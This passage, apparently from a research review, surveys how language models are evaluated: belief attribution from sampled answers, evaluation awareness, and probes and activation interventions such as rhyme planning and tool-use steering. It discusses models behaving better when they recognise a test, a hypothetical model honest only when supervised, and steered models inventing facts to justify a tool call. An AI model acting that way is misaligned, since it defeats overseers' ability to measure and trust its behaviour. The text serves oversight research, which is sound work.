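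Part of this consistency comes from differences between the cases. A 70-year-old with diabetes should get higher estimates than a healthy 25-year-old on every question about kidney disease. To see how beliefs vary within a case, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. In a related test, answers given after one piece of reasoning predicted other answers after the same piece better than they predicted answers after a different piece. An evaluator who reports "the model's belief" therefore needs to say whether the model holds that belief in general or only after a particular piece of reasoning.

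A number that predicts all 16 answers need not correspond to any single representation in the network. Each prompt produces its own network state, and Smolin and Wilder calculate z by combining the answers to all the prompts. Suppose a network uses one circuit for bets and another for screening decisions, and both learned the same medical facts. Their answers would rise and fall together from patient to patient, so one value of z would predict both, but changing the circuit for bets would leave the screening decisions unchanged. Smolin and Wilder found that adding a second latent variable did not improve the predictions. This suggests that one number is enough to describe the answers, but it does not show that the network stores one number. They leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

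### If a belief is a pattern of behaviour

Philosophers known as interpretationists would deny that anything is missing from this account. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them (summarised by Goldstein and Lederman 2025, quoted in Smolin and Wilder). If they are right, the network with two circuits believes that the patient is at risk, because its answers fit that belief. Continuation rates across many prompts would be direct evidence of what a model believes or wants, and behaviourally equivalent networks would have the same beliefs.

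This is a serious position, since people usually attribute beliefs to each other without examining anyone's brain. It also doesn't imply that the coin-flipping program is a deceiver, because treating the program as two independent coins predicts its behaviour better than assuming it aims to deceive.

Attributing beliefs or intentions to a model from its behaviour requires evidence from a wide range of situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that beliefs and intentions are ultimately grounded in behaviour, because they predict what an agent would do in other circumstances. But it argues that language models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. If an evaluator changes a prompt to give a model a different belief, the model may instead play a character who has that belief. It can be hard to tell from the model's answers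 which has happened.

Many functionalists also require more than interpretationists do. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other internal states, which continuation rates don't measure directly.

Even if interpretationism is right, knowing a model's beliefs in this sense doesn't tell us how the network produces its answers. We also can't assume that a pattern holds outside the range of prompts tested. Suppose one model is always honest and another is honest only when supervised. If every test prompt mentions supervision, their continuation rates will be the same. An interpretationist can say that the two models have different motives, but can't tell from these tests which model is which. Smolin and Wilder's evidence covers single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and they leave other kinds of task to future work.

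### From tests to use

A model's rate of misbehavior in use is an average of its continuation rates over the prefixes that occur there. A test averages over prefixes an evaluator chose, often because they are difficult. The two averages can differ greatly even if the model treats each prefix the same in both settings.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict how a new model would behave after release. They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset where they could compare this method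 with a test made of deliberately difficult prompts, their predictions were right 92% of the time, against 54% for the test. But for GPT-5.4, their predictions were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product, and had little to do with the use of older conversations. Surrounding software may also affect different models differently. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the same added software and instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on one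 measure but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

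Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use will be about 9.6%. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test because it realises its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

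It is less clear how often recognition changes behaviour in practice. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. By contrast, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models became less willing to start a war when the prompt said that it was testing their alignment. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 35 open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, but fell further, to 12.2%, when it said that the situation was real. The models may simply have become more cautious when a prompt emphasised that their answer mattered.

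Checking whether models mention being tested doesn't settle the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that adding or removing such remarks has at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. But as with the sentences about self-preservation, removing the remark leaves the rest of the prompt in place, including whatever made it look like a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not treat the absence of such remarks as evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

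If a model behaves better in tests, it may be doing so in order to pass, or it may have learned to be careful with exam-like prompts because its training contained many of them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour within the test can't distinguish these cases. More realistic prompts would help to predict what the model does in use in either case, but they are hardest to write for the most serious risks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which models are probably not yet used, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test. Using real conversations doesn't solve this problem, because serious failures may be too rare to appear even in a million of them.

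## What probes and interventions on the network add

Two networks that work differently inside can produce the same continuations at the same rates, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model produces its output has to examine its activations, either by reading them with a probe or by changing them with an intervention.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts, records its activations at a chosen layer and token, and labels each record with the property of interest, such as the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe predicts the labels well. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts.

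Continuation rates limit how accurately any probe can predict an outcome. All continuations of a prefix start from the same network state, so a probe must make the same prediction for all of them. If 60% end in "yes" and 40% in "no", no probe can be right more than 60% of the time for that prefix. Conversely, if a probe correctly predicts the final answer for 95% of new responses, the answers it picks must have an average continuation rate of about 95% at those prefixes. A probe can therefore support a claim about continuation rates without any resampling.

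A failed probe is harder to interpret. An outcome can be nearly certain before the model has worked it out, as in the multiplication example, so there is no answer yet for the probe to read. The probe might also be too simple or applied to the wrong layer. A successful probe supports the information claim only if it beats a good classifier given only the text, and it never supports the use claim by itself.

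### How an intervention works

To steer a model, a researcher usually averages the activations over texts that have some property, subtracts the average over texts that lack it, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and token, v is the difference between the averages, and α sets the strength. Activation patching instead replaces h with activations the model produced while processing another text. In both cases, the model continues from the altered state, and the evaluator counts hits as before.

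These counts come from an altered network, so they can differ between two networks that have the same continuation rates when unaltered, such as the two adding networks described earlier. If an intervention changes the rate in the predicted way, the later computation responds to the activations it altered, which supports the claim that the network uses them.

To support a claim about which algorithm a network uses, researchers need several interventions for which the algorithm predicts different results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the researchers found activations that represented Texas. When they replaced these with activations for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the activations for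 Dallas, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed those for "capital", it gave words that were not capitals. These results fit a network that first finds the state and then its capital. A direct link from Dallas to Austin would not explain them on its own, though the researchers found that the model has such a link as well.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have selected "rabbit" before starting the second line and written towards it, or it might have written a sensible line and chosen a rhyme only at the last word. Either process could produce a high rate of good rhymes, so that rate doesn't show which one the model used.

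To distinguish them, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's computations with 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which changed the probability of the final word only when they did so at the line break.

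Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line. The model dropped the comparison that led up to "rabbit" and wrote a line that led to "habit". If the model were improvising the ending, we wouldn't expect this change, because an ending the model hasn't chosen yet can't influence the words before it. In 25 randomly chosen poems, activating the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

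The activation experiments show that the model can write towards a target a researcher supplies. The "rabbit" features were also active without any intervention, and suppressing them changed the line, which is better evidence that the model normally writes towards a target. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

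Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the probe at the line break did well, and in the largest model of each family it clearly beat a probe at the next token.

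Patching gave different results for models that had similar probe results. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then used the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The 95% interval was wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same change had almost no effect at any layer, but patching the last word of the first line worked well. These two models apparently get the rhyme from that word and don't seem to depend on the copy that can be read at the line break.

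Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B by testing attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. A researcher who tested only one head at a time might have concluded that none mattered.

Some successful interventions affect only the next word. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used open transcoders on models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, activating a chosen word's features at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. An evaluator who measured only the next token would have recorded a very strong effect and could have mistaken it for control over the plan.

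Jacopin also replaced the model's entire state at the line break with its state from another poem, a test that does not depend on finding the right features. The two poems differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. He describes planning as "not recovered" rather than refuted, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models.

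Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *What's the plan?*, they call implicit planning universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models, steering each at a single token, either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever had more effect. Steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But when the steering is at the last word, the changed rhyme can't distinguish planning from improvisation, because the model may process the first line as if it had ended in another word and look for a rhyme with that word only when it reaches the end of the second line.

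Another of their tests needs no access to activations. They took couplets in which a model had written the second line, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply the ending again. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle of the line leads towards it. The topic could explain some of this, because a first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which "light" would complete.

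*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) combines steering with resampling. Steering the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed both the rhyme and the words before it. When the unsteered model was given the original first line and these new middle words, it still used the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new words did not force the new rhyme. Together, these studies give good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes and that Gemma-3-27B uses a representation of the rhyme at the line break. For most smaller models, late improvisation remains at least as plausible as planning.

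### Reading an answer before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models keep reasoning in writing after they have become confident of an answer, and calls this performative reasoning.

The researchers studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. At successive points in each response, they predicted the model's final choice among four options in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, forced the model to answer at that point, and gave the text so far to a monitor, another language model. The monitor could answer "N/A" if the text had not yet indicated a choice. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to weight and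 combines their activations.

On MMLU-Redux, which has mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues quantified the contrast by smoothing the accuracy curves, calculating their slopes at every 5% of the response, and averaging the difference between the two slopes.

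If the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.80 to 0.95 over a response while the monitor's rises from 0.15 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.80 per response, a difference of 0.65. If both rise by 0.50, the difference is 0.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
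| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure also compares only how fast the curves rise. If a probe were right 90% of the time and a monitor 30% of the time throughout, the score would be 0, even though much of what the probe detected would be missing from the text. The 0.012 therefore means that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same pace, not that they were equally accurate.

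The results show that the answer to an easy question is available long before the text states it, but they are weaker evidence that the model has decided on it by then. Another capable model could probably predict many of the answers from the questions alone, so part of the probe's early success may reflect how easy the questions are. A model that checks a correct first guess would also produce the same curves as one that writes out reasoning after it has already decided.

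In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. The model then identified the question as one about Python 3 and changed its answer. Such changes appear to be uncommon on easy questions. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. So most of the remaining reasoning did little to improve the answers. The researchers did not intervene on the activations to test whether the early signal caused the answers.

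Not all of the reasoning was performative. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe assigned at least 90% confidence to the final answer throughout. These responses contained fewer reconsiderations, realisations or changes of direction than the others (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). But shifts in the probe's output did not consistently come before or after such phrases.

### When the probe reads the next word

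A model often names several candidate answers before it gives its final one, and its activations just before each name have to contain the information needed to write it. A probe trained to predict the final answer could pick up this information about the next name instead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes of the same kind on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and one to predict its final answer.

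One study used artificial reasoning puzzles whose candidates all play the same role in the text, so superficial cues don't reveal the answer. Probes were applied to the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, in responses where it had not yet named the right one. They identified the next name 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance). Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

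Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of these puzzles, so the final answer was nearly certain all along, yet the probe could barely detect it. The model may not have computed the answer yet, as in the multiplication example, or the probe may have missed a faint signal. To test the probe, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, it raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect a signal of that strength, but it might still miss one that was weaker or in a different form.

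The order reversed when they tested Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model on MMLU questions, using an attention probe like the one in "Reasoning Theater". At points where the next option the model would mention differed from its final answer, the probe for the next mention beat a simple baseline by 23.0 percentage points. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, and it worked even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's final answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it tracked the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

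The two experiments differed in model, task, type of probe and choice of tokens, so they don't show what caused the reversal. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and task separately, but the probe for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles. They rightly don't treat this failure as evidence that the information was absent. An evaluator should therefore train probes for both the next mention and the answer at the same tokens.

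Their steering test was also inconclusive. They steered the activations towards a different answer just before the model answered, where steering should have been easiest, but none of 400 answers changed. In a later exploratory test, they replaced the whole state at one layer just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random point in the same response, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. A state can therefore strongly control the next name but have little visible effect on the final answer.

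### Steering a decision to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether reasoning models choose an action before they reason about it. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B two sets of requests, along with descriptions of software tools, and recorded whether each model used a tool. They applied a linear probe to the activations just before the first token of reasoning. Given one case in which the model used a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe scored the tool-use case higher more than 90% of the time on both sets of requests.

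The prompt may explain much of this. In one of the two sets, the cases that called for no tool were requests that none of the available tools could handle. A classifier that read only the request and the tool descriptions might predict most of the decisions. The probe may have detected whether a suitable tool existed rather than what the model had decided. A stricter test would use requests on which the model sometimes makes the wrong choice and check whether the probe's output matches the model's choice or the correct one.

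The researchers then steered the models with the average difference between the two groups' activations. This flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions across models and settings, and between 11% and 79% at the strongest settings with reasoning switched on. Steering with an unrelated direction of similar size flipped none, so the effect was not just general disruption.

They calculated the steering vector from activations before the reasoning began, but applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout the response. The flips therefore show that the direction can influence the decision, but not that the state before the reasoning normally settles it. The vector could have changed later reasoning or acted directly on the tool call at the end. Steering only at the last token before the reasoning would test the claim about timing.

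The text often justified the steered choice. One user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models acted as judges and compared the steered and unsteered responses. On the main set of requests, there were 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool and the judges agreed on a category. In 53 of them, they judged that it had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. This shows that written reasoning can rationalise a choice imposed on the network, but not that the model's ordinary reasoning does the same.

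### Whether steering shows the normal mechanism

Steering can identify an activation pattern that controls a model's output without showing what normally produces that pattern. Similarly, moving a clock's hands by hand changes the time it shows but doesn't reveal the mechanism that usually turns them.

In Jacopin's rhyme experiments, steering at the last token of a prompt that ended just before the rhyming word raised the probability of the chosen word to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. But the features he suppressed and activated had all been inactive at that token. Suppressing an inactive feature removes nothing and only pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The steering therefore changed the output without interfering with a plan the model had been using at that token.

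Showing how the network normally produces a behaviour requires evidence from runs without steering. The relevant activations should be present on ordinary text and vary with the outcome, and suppressing or replacing them should change the behaviour. The intervention should also work with activations of a natural size. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject one group of features at six times its usual activation to change the model's output. This shows that the network can respond to that group but leaves more doubt about its usual role. Patching avoids unnatural sizes because the model produced the replacement values itself, though the combination of old and new activations may never occur on ordinary text.

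A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. In the grid-world study, steering towards an action worked no better than steering in a random direction. The network may have no representation of the action, the representation may lie elsewhere, or the network may be able to recover the same information from another part of the text. A researcher can narrow down these explanations by first showing that the method changes the output in a case where they expect it to.

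### What internal tools add in practice

Once trained, a probe takes much less compute than resampling. Measuring the continuation rate at 200 points in a response, with 100 continuations each, requires 20,000 continuations, while a probe can read all 200 points from activations the model has already computed. Boppana and colleagues therefore suggest using probes to stop a model once it has an answer. But the probe is trained on completed responses, and an evaluator can check the probe's confidence only against what the model goes on to write, and must repeat that check on a new task.

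Examining a network's internals can also reveal possibilities that an evaluator had not thought to test. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, without a full table of sums or carrying. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. An evaluator would not have discovered the actual procedure from the model's correct answers or from this explanation.

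But such tools are difficult to use and often reveal little. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as selected successes. The results can also depend on arbitrary choices. In one of Jacopin's tests, the target word's probability rose by a factor of 3.5 when one feature represented the new rhyme and by a factor of 33,860 when another did. Even the larger increase brought the probability to only 0.009, so reporting the ratio alone would be misleading. He also found that earlier code had read activations from the wrong place in the network and showed rhyme features as active where the correct values were exactly zero.

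Sampling is more direct for an evaluator who only needs to know how often a model gives a harmful answer. Probes and interventions are more useful when the evaluator wants to know why the model gives that answer, or when sampling is limited because the outcome is rare or the model may recognize that it is being tested.

### Whether internal evidence can convince by itself

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should mainly study how a model's internal states change, rather than its written reasoning. Wang points out that written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer, that activations can indicate whether an answer is correct before the text does, and that changing a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Activations might also distinguish the two models imagined earlier, one always honest and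 one honest only when supervised, where behavioural tests could not.

The counterargument is that activations don't come with labels. Researchers call a feature "rabbit" because of the texts that activate it, and call it part of a plan because changing it alters the line the model writes. Friedman and Duede's point about beliefs and working assumptions applies here too, as does the finding that many explanations can fit one small XOR network.

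These positions are closer than they look. Wang gives the most weight to interventions that keep the amount of computation equal, and treats a probe without a causal follow-up as evidence only about when information becomes available. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects of interventions on the model's outputs their most important validation. Internal evidence alone can show that information is present at a certain point, but to call that information a decision or a belief, a researcher also has to show how it affects behaviour.

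### A combined protocol

Suppose a model reviews expense claims, reasons in writing, and ends with "approve" or "reject". An evaluator suspects the model has already decided by the end of its first paragraph, and sets the criteria before collecting any data. The numbers below are invented.

The evaluator first has the model write one response to each of 200 claims, cuts each response after its first paragraph, and samples 100 continuations of the remaining prefix. All 200 responses stay in the analysis, however they end. On average, the more common verdict appears in 94% of a prefix's continuations, so the outcome is nearly certain for most claims. No probe can predict verdicts from these prefixes with more than about 94% accuracy.

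Next, the evaluator trains a probe on responses to 1,000 other claims. The probe correctly predicts 91% of the verdicts on the 200 test claims. A strong language model trained to predict them from the text alone gets 80%, and always guessing "approve" gets 60%. A probe trained on shuffled verdicts should also fall to about 60%. Following Han and colleagues, the evaluator then tests the probe at tokens just before the model mentions the verdict it will not end up giving. If the probe switches to that verdict each time, it is detecting the next word. Suppose it keeps predicting the final verdict instead.

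For the intervention, the evaluator writes 50 pairs of claims that differ only in one amount, which makes the model approve one and reject the other. Both claims in a pair get the same first paragraph, which the model could plausibly have written for either. The evaluator replaces the state at the paragraph's last token for the approved claim with the state from the rejected claim, then samples 100 continuations.

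| Source of the replacement state | Rate of "approve" |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.95 |
| The same claim | 0.95 |
| A different approved claim | 0.93 |
| The rejected claim in the pair | 0.40 |

The test in the second row checks that the software works, and the test in the third checks that replacing a state does not itself disrupt the verdict. The fall to 0.40 shows that the model uses something in the replaced state that differs between approved and rejected claims. Because results may vary between claims, the evaluator calculates the uncertainty over the 50 pairs rather than the 5,000 continuations.

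If the rate had stayed near 0.95, the evaluator would have patched the amount in the claim itself. If that patch changed the rate but the one at the end of the paragraph did not, this would suggest that the model retrieves the amount from the claim when it is needed, as Qwen3-32B apparently does with rhymes. If neither patch changed the rate, the method would have failed, and the test would provide no evidence about a decision.

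The last step tests whether the state also influences the reasoning. The evaluator has the patched model write a second paragraph, then gives the original claim and both paragraphs to the unpatched model. If "approve" returns to 0.90, the second paragraph carried over little of the patch's effect. If it stays near 0.45, the patched state led the model to write reasoning that favours rejection. This second result, together with the probe's, would be good evidence that for claims like these the model reaches an internal decision by the end of the first paragraph.
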